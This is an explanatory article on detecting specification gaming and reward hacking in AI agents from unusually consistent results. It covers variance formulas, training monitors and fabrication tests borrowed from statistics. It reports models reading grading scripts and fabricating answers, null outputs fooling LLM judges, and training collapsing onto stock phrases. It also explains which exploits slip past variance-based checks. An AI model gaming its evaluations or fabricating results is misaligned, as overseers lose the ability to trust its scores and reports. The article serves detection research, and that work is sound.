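# Detecting specification gaming from agent behavior that is too consistent

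## What specification gaming is, and why evaluation results vary

Specification gaming means getting a high score by satisfying the scoring rule but not its purpose. Researchers mostly use the term for AI agents, which are programs that work on a task by taking an action, observing the result and acting again. Developers and customers judge agents largely by their scores, so an agent that games a test can look like one that is good at the job.

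Suppose an agent attempts the same task twenty times and gets the same high score each time. It may be skilled enough to do equally well on every attempt, or it may have found a flaw in the scoring that gives it a high score however badly it does the task. An agent working honestly usually has some bad luck, so results that show none might be a reason for suspicion. The strength of that reason depends on how much an honest agent's scores would have varied.

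*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. The score is the number of cells that look clean to a simple sensor, up to a maximum of 24. The robot can carry each piece of dirt to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug, which the sensor counts as clean. Osei wrote one program for each approach and ran both on 20 random layouts. The rug program scored 24.0 every time and removed no dirt. The program that used the bin averaged 23.9, with a typical deviation of 0.4, and delivered an average of 3.6 of the four pieces.

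The two programs tie on average score. Their spreads differ in the suspicious direction, but only slightly. Seventeen layouts ending on 24 and three on 23 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4. A slightly faster honest program would have reached 24 on every layout too, eliminating the difference.

### Agents, runs and scores

An agent usually consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a rule for what counts as success. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and the procedure that assigns the score a "grader". The evaluator is whoever sets the test and reads the results, together with the grader they rely on.

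The return is the total score the agent collects in one run. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula as $G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where each $R$ is the reward after one action and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Many tests of language-model agents give a single mark at the end, often just pass or fail, so the return is that mark.

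The trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations in one run. For a language-model agent, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) constructs it by joining the opening instructions, the model's first response, the environment's reply (such as a command's output), the model's second response, and so on to the end.

### What counts as gaming

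Specification gaming, by the standard definition, is behavior that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

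*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming in language models as an action that the developers or users did not intend but that the evaluation function scores highly. An exploit is a particular behavior that takes advantage of a flaw in the evaluation function. "Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming, though some writers use it only for exploits that arise during training.

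In one setting designed by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the agent has to complete a batch of small tasks, each described in its own text file, but one of the files is empty. The prompt explains that a loose automatic check will look for an answer to every task in the right format. An honest agent would report the empty file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading script, which checked only the format, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. All the frontier models they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

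The "did not intend" half of the test is hard to apply because scores do not record the designers' intentions. Krakovna and colleagues placed the flipped block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37 at the other. Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The researchers had no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight in a customer-service test, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. An unusual way of reaching an answer is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and an evaluator who has only scores cannot see how the model reached its answer.

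### Where variation comes from

Anyone who repeats an evaluation will usually see the results move. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, traced the movement to every component of a test, from the wording of the task to the scoring function. The main sources are these:

- Random starting states. Many simulated environments place the agent, or the objects around it, at random before each run, as Osei's layouts did.
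- Randomness in the environment during the run. A tool times out, a website limits requests, or a simulated customer phrases a complaint differently. The software that manages the test adds variation of its own through retries and time limits.
- Sampling of the model's outputs. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how readily it draws unlikely tokens, and at temperature 0 it should always take the likeliest. Even there, Bjarnason and colleagues found that benchmark scores differed from run to run. They attribute this to details of the computation such as rounding, parallel processing and the grouping of requests.
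- Differences between tasks. An agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, so scores spread out across a benchmark even if chance plays no part within any single run.
- Noise in the grading. A language model acting as grader can give different marks to identical work, and a rule that accepts near-matches can go either way on a borderline answer.

Small differences between runs can grow as the runs continue. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of the trajectory and then followed different solution strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, variance was highest on complex tasks that span several applications, which give an agent more chances to make an early mistake. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

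Some runs also agree because they are not independent. Leftover files, cached data or a shared memory limit can make several runs succeed or fail together. Anthropic's engineers found Claude examining the git history (the saved record of code changes) from earlier attempts, which gave it an unfair advantage on some tasks. An evaluator who finds suspiciously steady results should first rule out such connections between runs.

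### Measuring the spread

Variance measures how widely a set of scores is spread around its mean. For example, five runs scoring 86, 86, 90, 94 and 94 have a mean of 90. Their distances from the mean are −4, −4, 0, 4 and 4, and the squares of those distances add up to 64. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 16. The divisor is four rather than five because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, so it is closer to them than the true mean would be. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 4, and is in the same units as the scores. Five runs that all score 90 have the same mean but a variance of zero.

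Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview on a minimal scaffold, solved 31.4% of the issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. Its runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across all the agents, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Those totals look fairly steady because averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation in individual tasks. On a second scaffold, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. An evaluator looking for unnatural steadiness has to examine repeated runs of individual tasks, because a benchmark total can be steady even when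 the agent is erratic.

Mustahsan and colleagues separate the two kinds of movement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, a tool from psychology and medicine. It divides the variance between tasks, $\sigma_b^2$, by the total of the variance between and within tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

A coefficient near 1 means that scores differ mainly because some tasks are harder than others. A low coefficient means that the agent's results on the same task vary between runs, or that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.304 over 64 runs per question, so about 70% of the variance was run-to-run noise. GPT-5 reached 0.629. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports, from a different comparison, that about 54% of the score variance among genuine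 attempts was run-to-run noise and the rest came from how the experimenters had configured the agent. Repeatability in that study also varied greatly between tasks, so the normal spread for one task may not apply to another.

The coefficient is undefined for the agent in the opening example. If an agent gets full marks on every run of every task, both variances are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

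### Returns, trajectories and outputs

"Too consistent" can describe an agent's returns, its trajectories, or its outputs, meaning the answers, files or code it leaves behind. One of these can stay constant while another varies. In the data-entry setting, any fabricated summary in the right format earns the same mark, so the returns would stay constant even if the agent invented a different article on each run. Osei's rug program also gets a constant score, but it has to take a different path to the dirt on each layout.

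Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of outcomes and trajectories separately. Their outcome consistency depends only on how often repeated runs of a task succeed. For trajectories, they use two measures. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Only the second measure distinguishes two runs that contain the same actions in a different order.

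How much an evaluator can learn about an agent's behavior depends on what they measure. If every run passes, a pass/fail return is identical across runs. But the trajectories, which may contain hundreds of steps, can still be very similar or quite different.

### Same task, different tasks

Same-task consistency is how similar an agent's runs are when the evaluator repeats a task unchanged, which shows how much its behavior varies by chance. Across-task sameness is how similar the agent's behavior is on tasks that should call for different behavior. Evaluators can use it to check whether the behavior depends on the task at all.

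*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an automatic repair system that had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the program's output was in order, and the system produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list. Running that program a thousand times on one list would not reveal the problem, because a correct sorting program also gives the same answer every time. Running it on two lists with different contents would reveal the problem, because the output should change but doesn't.

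Sameness across tasks does not reveal every exploit either. In another setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service agent is told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The exploit is to leave the link out more often when the customer is angry. Gaming here shows up as a difference in behavior, because an honest agent would send the link every time. An evaluator therefore needs to know which behavior should change between tasks before counting sameness for or against an agent.

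### Competence or exploitation

Competence is enough to explain the agent's twenty identical high scores. Rabanser and colleagues take their standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variance as a liability and US regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. By those standards, developers should aim for consistency. An agent's scores also vary less as its pass rate approaches 100%. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the variance of its pass/fail score is $p(1-p)$: 0.25 for an agent that passes half the time, 0.0475 at 95%, and zero for one that never fails.

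Exploitation can also produce these scores, because an exploit can skip the parts of a task where chance affects the result. Osei's rug program never has to reach the bin before its 40 steps run out, and the empty-list program never has to compare two numbers. Near-perfect results have raised suspicion for this reason before. An engineer evolving software to brake landing aircraft got them almost immediately and went looking for a fault in the simulator.

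Low variance without a high score supports neither explanation. On the expense task in *SaaS-Bench*, the Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests only that it failed the same way each time.

Common checks on agents look for too much variation but not too little. Bista includes a short program that flags repeated training runs when the standard deviation of their scores exceeds 30% of the mean, but it sets no lower limit. The outcome-consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues averages $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task, so an agent that successfully gamed every run of every task would earn a perfect 1. They warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user does not share.

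## How an exploit changes the spread of scores, actions and outputs

An exploit's effect on the spread of an agent's results depends mostly on how often it works. An exploit that works on every run tends to remove variation, while one that works on only some runs splits the scores into two groups, which can be much further apart than honest scores would be.

### How an exploit removes variation

Honest scores vary partly because some tasks are harder than others, and an exploit can remove that variation. In the aircraft-braking example, an aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a cable attached to two drums, and software had to control the pressure on the drums so that the aircraft stopped quickly but smoothly. Lehman and colleagues recount that the engineer, Robert Feldt, expected evolution to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.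 These solutions created a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over, sometimes to zero. The simulator then gave a perfect score, because zero force puts no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. The near-perfect scores for heavy bombers were especially suspicious because a heavy bomber should be harder to stop than a light aircraft.

Scores also stop varying when an exploit raises them all to the maximum. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, programs evolved to match target outputs stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors, even though the programs were still broken.

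An exploit can also replace many different pieces of work with one routine. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed an extreme case in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. They tested one on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a language model judges each answer against one from GPT-4. The null model's text exploited a weakness in how the judge processed its evaluation form. Its win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for answer length and 76.9% before it. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%.

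The null model gave the same output for every prompt, but its scores still varied. It won 84.0% of its comparisons when each was counted as a win or a loss, so the variance of its score across prompts was 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. The leading community entry won 79.5%, for a variance of about 0.16. An evaluator would have learned little from that difference, but could have found the problem by reading the null model's answers to any two prompts.

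The exploit's success also depended on the judge. A simpler, hand-written version had a corrected win rate of 76.8% when GPT-4 was the judge, but under 3% with either of two Llama 3 models. Changing only the judge could therefore make a consistently winning output lose consistently.

### Training that collapses onto one kind of answer

Zheng and colleagues wrote their constant answer deliberately, but training can lead a model to something similar. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer against a reference solution and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only short stock phrases, like those that introduce a solution, and the judge kept rewarding them.

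During the collapse, response length fell sharply to below 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. KL divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Both measurements were very different in a training run that did not collapse.

The scores may not have become as uniform as the answers. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same judge on a benchmark of general questions, it accepted each of three such English phrases on 67% to 71% of the questions. A model that always answered with one of these phrases would score 1 on about 70% of the questions and 0 on the rest. Its scores would have a variance of 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25 for a pass/fail score.

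Collapsed answers can be long. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a model whose outputs grew to about 8,180 tokens, the maximum length, while its accuracy settled at 13.3%. The entropy of its trajectories, a measure of how unpredictable they were, fell to 0.005. Raising the sampling temperature did not prevent the gaming.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made models' outputs collapse onto a template. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but a stress test gave five points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for any other response. In the worst configurations, the collapse was nearly total. A model that always used the phrase would have constant outputs and a constant reward, even though it would be wrong to refuse the harmless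 questions. Because the reward openly favored a single phrase, the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training ends this way.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that checks on individual outputs can miss a collapse in variety, because each output may score well on the qualities being measured. The collapse appears only when someone compares many outputs. But a loss of variety is weak evidence of an exploit, because ordinary training causes it too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Their outputs became less diverse while their scores on WildBench, a test of response quality, rose from −2.0 to 6.1.

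Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, provide a way to separate same-task consistency from across-task sameness. They start from a standard identity in information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the task input and $Z$ is the agent's written reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the variety in the reasoning across all inputs. $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the input is fixed, so it is low when same-task consistency is high. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, so it is low when across-task sameness is high.

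The same two quantities, variety between attempts at one task and dependence on the task, can describe outputs. A correct sorting program's output depends on its input but doesn't vary between runs on the same input, while a null model's output does neither. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious condition, which they call template collapse, in which agents' reasoning varied between attempts at the same task but hardly depended on which task it was.

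To detect template collapse, in which reasoning loses its connection to the prompts, Wang and colleagues calculated which prompt in a batch made each piece of reasoning most probable. If the connection is lost, this method finds the right prompt only by chance, or 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64. A related estimate of mutual information had a correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while measures of entropy had weak negative correlations. Wang and colleagues studied training failures rather than exploits, so these figures do not show how well the method would catch gaming.

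### How an exploit adds variation

An exploit that sometimes fails can greatly increase the spread of an agent's returns. Suppose the exploit works in a share $q$ of runs, and in the others the agent scores as it would by honest work. Let $D$ be the mean return of the exploit runs minus that of the honest runs. The overall mean is then $(1-q)D$ below the exploit mean and $qD$ above the honest mean.

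The total variance is the average variance within the two groups plus the average squared distance of their means from the overall mean. That second part is

$$q(1-q)^2D^2 + (1-q)q^2D^2 = q(1-q)D^2$$

because the factors $(1-q)$ and $q$ left over after taking out $q(1-q)D^2$ add up to 1. The full formula is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var} = q\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{exploit}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{honest}) + q(1-q)D^2$$

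The last term is zero if the exploit never works or always works, and largest if it works half the time.

A bug in the Atari game Q\*bert shows how much an exploit can raise a score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network and moves it toward the changes that score best. One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a seemingly random way. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000.

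This network triggered the bug in eight of 30 test runs and scored low in the other 22. Each run began with up to 30 inactive moves to vary the conditions. The mean score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050.

The formula reproduces that spread. With $q = 8/30$, the product $q(1-q)$ is 0.196, and its square root is 0.442. Multiplying by a gap of 980,000 points gives a standard deviation of about 433,000, even without counting the variation within each group. The gap follows from the published mean. If the low runs averaged between 0 and 5,000 points, the gap must have been between 968,000 and 987,000, which puts the predicted standard deviation between 428,000 and 437,000.

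The formula also gives the point at which an exploit starts to make scores steadier than honest work. Suppose the exploit earns exactly the same return whenever it works. The total variance is then lower than the honest variance only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{honest})}{D^2}$$

An exploit that adds two honest standard deviations to the score has to work in more than 75% of runs to lower the variance below the honest level. One that adds five has to work in more than 96%, and if it failed in one run out of twenty, the variance would be about 24% above the honest level. An exploit that adds less than one standard deviation lowers the variance however rarely it works. Osei's rug trick is an example, since it beat the honest cleaning program by only 0.1 points when the honest standard deviation was 0.4. Low variance is therefore a better sign of exploits that are very reliable or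 bring only a small gain, while an unreliable exploit with a large gain is more likely to raise the variance.

### Zero spread without an exploit

The Atari results also contain agents that scored the same in every run with no reported exploit. Each row below gives the results of one trained network over 30 test runs:

| Game | Mean ± standard deviation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 ± 0 | Perfect play in every run |
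| Q\*bert | 4,300 ± 0 | The same mediocre score in every run |
| Q\*bert | 263,242 ± 433,050 | The bug worked in 8 of 30 runs |
| Breakout | 105.7 ± 158 | A good strategy worked only from some starting conditions |

An alarm for low variance would flag the perfect Pong player and the mediocre Q\*bert player, but not the network that exploited the bug. Nine of the twelve Q\*bert results that Chrabaszcz and colleagues obtained had a standard deviation of zero, with mean scores from 1,250 to 12,775. Their networks always chose the action with the highest output, and the researchers added no variation except the inactive moves at the start. A memorized sequence of moves could produce such identical scores.

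The researchers also saw an agent repeatedly lure an enemy off the platforms. Each time, the agent lost a life but earned enough points to replace it. The researchers did not say which of their results came from this behavior, so the example does not show whether the exploit raised or lowered the spread.

High variance is ambiguous too, because a legitimate strategy can also produce it. In Breakout, where the player breaks down a wall with a ball, the best network made a hole in one side of the wall and shot the ball through it, but from some starting conditions it quickly lost. The standard deviation of its scores was 1.5 times the mean, nearly the same ratio as for the Q\*bert bug. The mixture formula applies to any method that works only some of the time, whether or not it is an exploit.

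### What to expect during training

When an agent discovers an exploit during training, the fraction $q$ of attempts that use it usually starts near zero and rises. If the exploit scores much better than honest attempts, the variance of the rewards should rise at first, peak when roughly half the attempts use the exploit, and then fall.

rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a check in a tool for monitoring reinforcement learning, looks for the middle of this process. By default it ignores the first 50 training steps and takes the variance over the next 20 as a baseline. It issues a warning if the variance later exceeds three times the baseline, and a critical alert at six times. It can also look for two clusters of reward, using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from a distribution with a single peak. The documentation gives the same reason for both checks: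 some samples are using the exploit and others are not.

The mixture formula shows which exploits the variance check could catch, assuming that exploit scores and honest scores vary equally within their own groups. If the group means are five standard deviations apart, the variance passes three times the baseline when about 9% of attempts use the exploit, and six times at about 28%. It drops back below three times the baseline once more than 91% use it. If the means are less than 2.8 standard deviations apart, the variance never triples. An exploit that is already common when rlwatch sets the baseline could also escape notice.

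Both checks work poorly on pass/fail rewards. These rewards always form two clusters unless every attempt gets the same result. Their variance cannot exceed 0.25, so it can triple only if the pass rate started below about 9% or above about 91%. A model that improves from a 5% to a 20% pass rate without gaming the reward can also set off the alarm, because its variance more than triples, from 0.0475 to 0.16. The rlwatch documentation recommends a higher threshold for pass/fail rewards.

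The coding tasks in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) have the same problem. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another three if it passed the tests, either by solving the problem or by exploiting a loophole in them. Rewards could therefore cluster at 0.5 and 3.5 before any gaming began, and once it did, the upper cluster would mix correct solutions with exploits.

Deng and colleagues' data also show that it is hard to predict when an exploit will take over. They recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half the attempts were gaming. A model that gamed more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Training with more attempts per problem or starting with easy problems could bring the onset forward. Even with identical settings, the onset varied between training runs. When they used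 five training runs to estimate the median onset in five more with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to smaller models, reduced the error to 11.3%.

Some exploits may spread without a burst of variance. For these, rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* check issues a warning when the average reward moves in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and changes by more than 0.1 in total. Learning the intended task produces the same pattern. According to the documentation, the check cannot distinguish the two, so users should read the model's outputs.

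GRPO, a common training method, helps explain both the rapid spread of an exploit and the low variance that follows. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt gets a value of about 2.6. If half of them succeed, each success gets a value of 1. A rare success therefore has a strong influence on the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that on very hard problems these rare successes often came from shortcuts, such as stating a correct answer to a geometry problem with no reasoning. Training on them sometimes damaged the model's existing abilities.

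Once every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the differences between rewards are all zero and provide no signal about which attempts were better. An exploit that always works can therefore persist, because the rewards don't push the model away from it. Rewards also become identical when the model learns to solve the task as intended every time.

Engineers already watch for falling variance, but mainly as a sign that training is breaking down. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training problems, lists a collapsing standard deviation of rewards among the warning signs that typically appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly fails. It also describes a sudden rise in KL divergence, which occurred in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed training run, as a frequent sign of reward hacking.

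When the spread of rewards narrows, the average reward helps to distinguish a breakdown from mastery or a reliable exploit. In *RAGEN* (2025), an agent was learning the block-pushing puzzle Sokoban when the average and spread of its rewards both fell at around step 10, which points to a breakdown.

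## Statistical tests for data that vary too little

Statisticians have long used tests for unusually low variation to catch people who invent research data. Such people tend to underestimate how much results vary by chance. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) gives the example that people asked to imagine four coin tosses almost never imagine four identical results, although a real coin produces them 12.5% of the time.

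Each test uses a model of honest sampling to calculate how often chance would produce data at least this regular. A small probability is evidence against that model, which may fail because someone invented the data, because of a reporting error, or because one of its assumptions never held. Researchers developed these tests for human data, so applying them to AI agents is an inference from the tests' assumptions.

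### Mendel's peas and the lower tail of chi-square

Gregor Mendel founded genetics with a series of crosses between pea plants, which he published in 1866. His theory predicted fixed ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones. An exact 3:1 ratio would have given 5,493 and 1,831. Each count was off by 19 seeds, and the standard deviation due to chance is about 37.

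One close result means little, but Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, found that Mendel's results were close almost everywhere. Fisher measured the fit with the chi-square statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O$ is an observed count and $E$ is the expected count. For the round and wrinkled seeds, the sum is 361/5,493 + 361/1,831, or about 0.26. If the theory is right and the counts differ from the expected ones only by chance, chi-square on average equals its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. That number is one here, because the total and the number of round seeds determine the number of wrinkled seeds.

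Chi-square tests usually look at the upper tail, since a large value means that the data fit the theory badly. A lower-tail test gives the probability of a value at or below the observed one. In Mendel's largest experiment, which followed three traits at once, chi-square was 15.3 with 26 degrees of freedom. Fisher wrote that genuine data might fit that well once in twenty trials. But the chi-squares of independent experiments can be added, along with their degrees of freedom, so weak evidence can accumulate. Fisher's total was 41.6 with 84 degrees of freedom, and he put the probability of a fit that good at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000.

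Fisher also found that some of Mendel's data agreed with a ratio that was slightly wrong. Mendel wanted to know which plants with a dominant trait would breed true, so he grew ten offspring from each and looked for the recessive trait. A plant that carried the recessive trait had a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten offspring that didn't show it, and Mendel would then have misclassified the plant as true-breeding. Of 600 plants, he should have counted about 222 as true-breeding. He reported 201, almost exactly the 200 he would have expected if no plants were misclassified. Including similar data from the three-trait experiment, Fisher calculated that an error this favorable to Mendel's expectation would occur by chance once in 444 trials.

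Careful work is a less plausible explanation for results that match a mistaken expectation than for results that match a correct one. An evaluator could look for such matches in a benchmark whose answer key contains errors. An agent that keeps matching the key on the faulty questions has probably seen the key or learned to predict it.

Fisher suggested that "some assistant who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel. Later writers offered more innocent explanations. Mendel may have stopped counting when a ratio looked right, discarded plants he thought stray pollen had contaminated, or struggled to classify some plants. Pires and Branco reviewed these proposals and concluded that each failed for biological or statistical reasons, or because it conflicted with Mendel's own account.

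Their own explanation is that Mendel repeated the experiments that fitted his theory worst and reported the better of the two results. In the version of their model that best matches the data, he repeated an experiment whenever its p-value was below about 0.2. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. Under this rule, data as regular as Mendel's would turn up about a third of the time. Mendel wrote that he repeated one poorly fitting experiment, but he published both results. Mild selection is therefore enough to explain the regularity, though the model can't establish whether Mendel selected his results.

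A developer who reruns an agent's bad evaluations and publishes the better scores would also produce data that vary too little, even if the agent never used an exploit. A lower-tail test on an agent's scores therefore requires a record of every run.

A test for too little variance also requires the right expected variance, which is easy to get wrong. In Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, the standard deviation was 1.0 percentage point. If the agent had the same 31.4% chance, its average, of solving each of the 500 issues, the standard deviation should have been about 2.1 points. Dividing the observed variance by the expected variance and multiplying by the nine degrees of freedom (one less than the number of runs) gives a chi-square of about 2.1. Under that assumption, a value that low would occur about 1% of the time.

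This apparently suspicious result is ordinary, because some issues are easy for the agent, others are nearly impossible, and neither kind adds much variation between runs. The correct expected variance for the number of solved issues is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving issue $i$. Unless all the issues are equally hard, that sum is smaller than the variance calculated from a single average success rate.

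### Standard deviations that are too similar

Fisher could calculate from Mendel's theory how much the counts should vary. Simonsohn had no such theory for the psychology experiments he examined, so he used the spread reported in the papers. In one paper, Sanna and colleagues tested whether people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. For one experiment, three groups of 15 people stood on a theater stage, in the orchestra pit or at ordinary floor level, and then poured hot sauce for another person to taste. The average amounts were very different, at 39.74, 85.74 and 65.73 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

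Simonsohn tested whether the three standard deviations were too similar as follows:

1. He calculated the standard deviation of the three standard deviations, which is 0.54.
2. He combined the three into a single estimate of the spread among individuals, 25.11.
3. For each group, he drew 15 random values from a normal distribution with the group's reported mean and a standard deviation of 25.11.
4. He calculated the three simulated standard deviations and their spread.
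5. He repeated this 100,000 times and counted how often the spread was 0.54 or less. It was in 1.3% of the simulations.

The third step favors the authors by assuming that the groups' true standard deviations are identical, which is as similar as they can be. A quick calculation gives almost the same answer. The standard error of a standard deviation (its typical error due to chance) is roughly the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2n}$, which here is 25.11/√30, or 4.58. The observed spread of the standard deviations is only 11.7% of that. Two times 0.117 squared is about 0.027, and a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom is that small or smaller about 1.4% of the time.

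A probability of 1.3% is too weak to support an accusation of misconduct, so Simonsohn pooled the paper's three experiments. The other two had p-values of .053 and .026. The experiments measured different things, such as grams of sauce and minutes spent on a task, so he divided each spread by its standard error before averaging. The average was 17.4% of a standard error, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers were as regular (p = .00015).

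Simonsohn ran the test because the numbers already looked odd to him, which makes a low p-value weaker evidence, so he also looked at other papers. Standard deviations varied much more in other authors' experiments with similar methods. Another paper by Sanna and colleagues, with three experiments of six to nine groups each, had a p-value below 1 in 58 billion.

He then obtained the raw data for the original paper and ruled out reporting errors. He ran new simulations that drew from the actual observations instead of a normal distribution, so an unusual distribution of scores could not explain the result. The p-value was .00011. The gap between the highest and lowest values was also nearly constant across groups. It was 10 in all three groups of one experiment, and 76, 76 and 74 in another.

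Simonsohn's second case was a twelve-group experiment by Smeesters and a colleague. They had predicted high quiz scores for six groups and low scores for the other six. Within each set of six, the averages were so close that only 21 of 100,000 simulations matched them. Smeesters suggested that he might have graded two questions wrongly, but Simonsohn pointed out that grading mistakes add noise. In another of Smeesters's datasets, the prices that people would pay for two nearly identical T-shirts were correlated at −0.67. When Simonsohn ran the study himself, the correlation was 0.80. Smeesters and the researcher in the first case both resigned after their institutions investigated.

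Comparison with colleagues can be even more informative when everyone uses the same equipment. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (Pitt and Hill, 2013) examined a laboratory worker's counts of cell colonies, which were made in sets of three and averaged to give the result. An easy way to fake a set is to write down the desired average, then add and subtract similar amounts to get the other two numbers. The rounded average was one of the three counts in 690 of this worker's 1,343 sets (51%), compared with 109 of 572 (19%) for other investigators. Under the standard model for random counts, the chance of this happening in a given set is at most 42%, whatever the true average is.

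An AI agent that games every run would usually pass Simonsohn's test. The test takes the spread within each group as given and checks whether the groups differ from one another as much as independent samples with that spread should. If an exploit gives every run of every task a score of 24, all the standard deviations are zero, and so are those in the test's simulated samples. The test could, however, reveal an agent that reports experiments it never ran. Suppose an agent has to train a small model under several settings, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator) for each, and report the means and standard deviations. If the agent invents the results, its standard deviations may be too similar across settings.

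Testing whether standard deviations are too similar across settings requires separate seeds for each setting, because shared seeds can make honest results similar. The scores also need room to vary. With pass/fail scores, the average determines the standard deviation, so settings with similar pass rates will always have similar standard deviations.

### Groups that match too well

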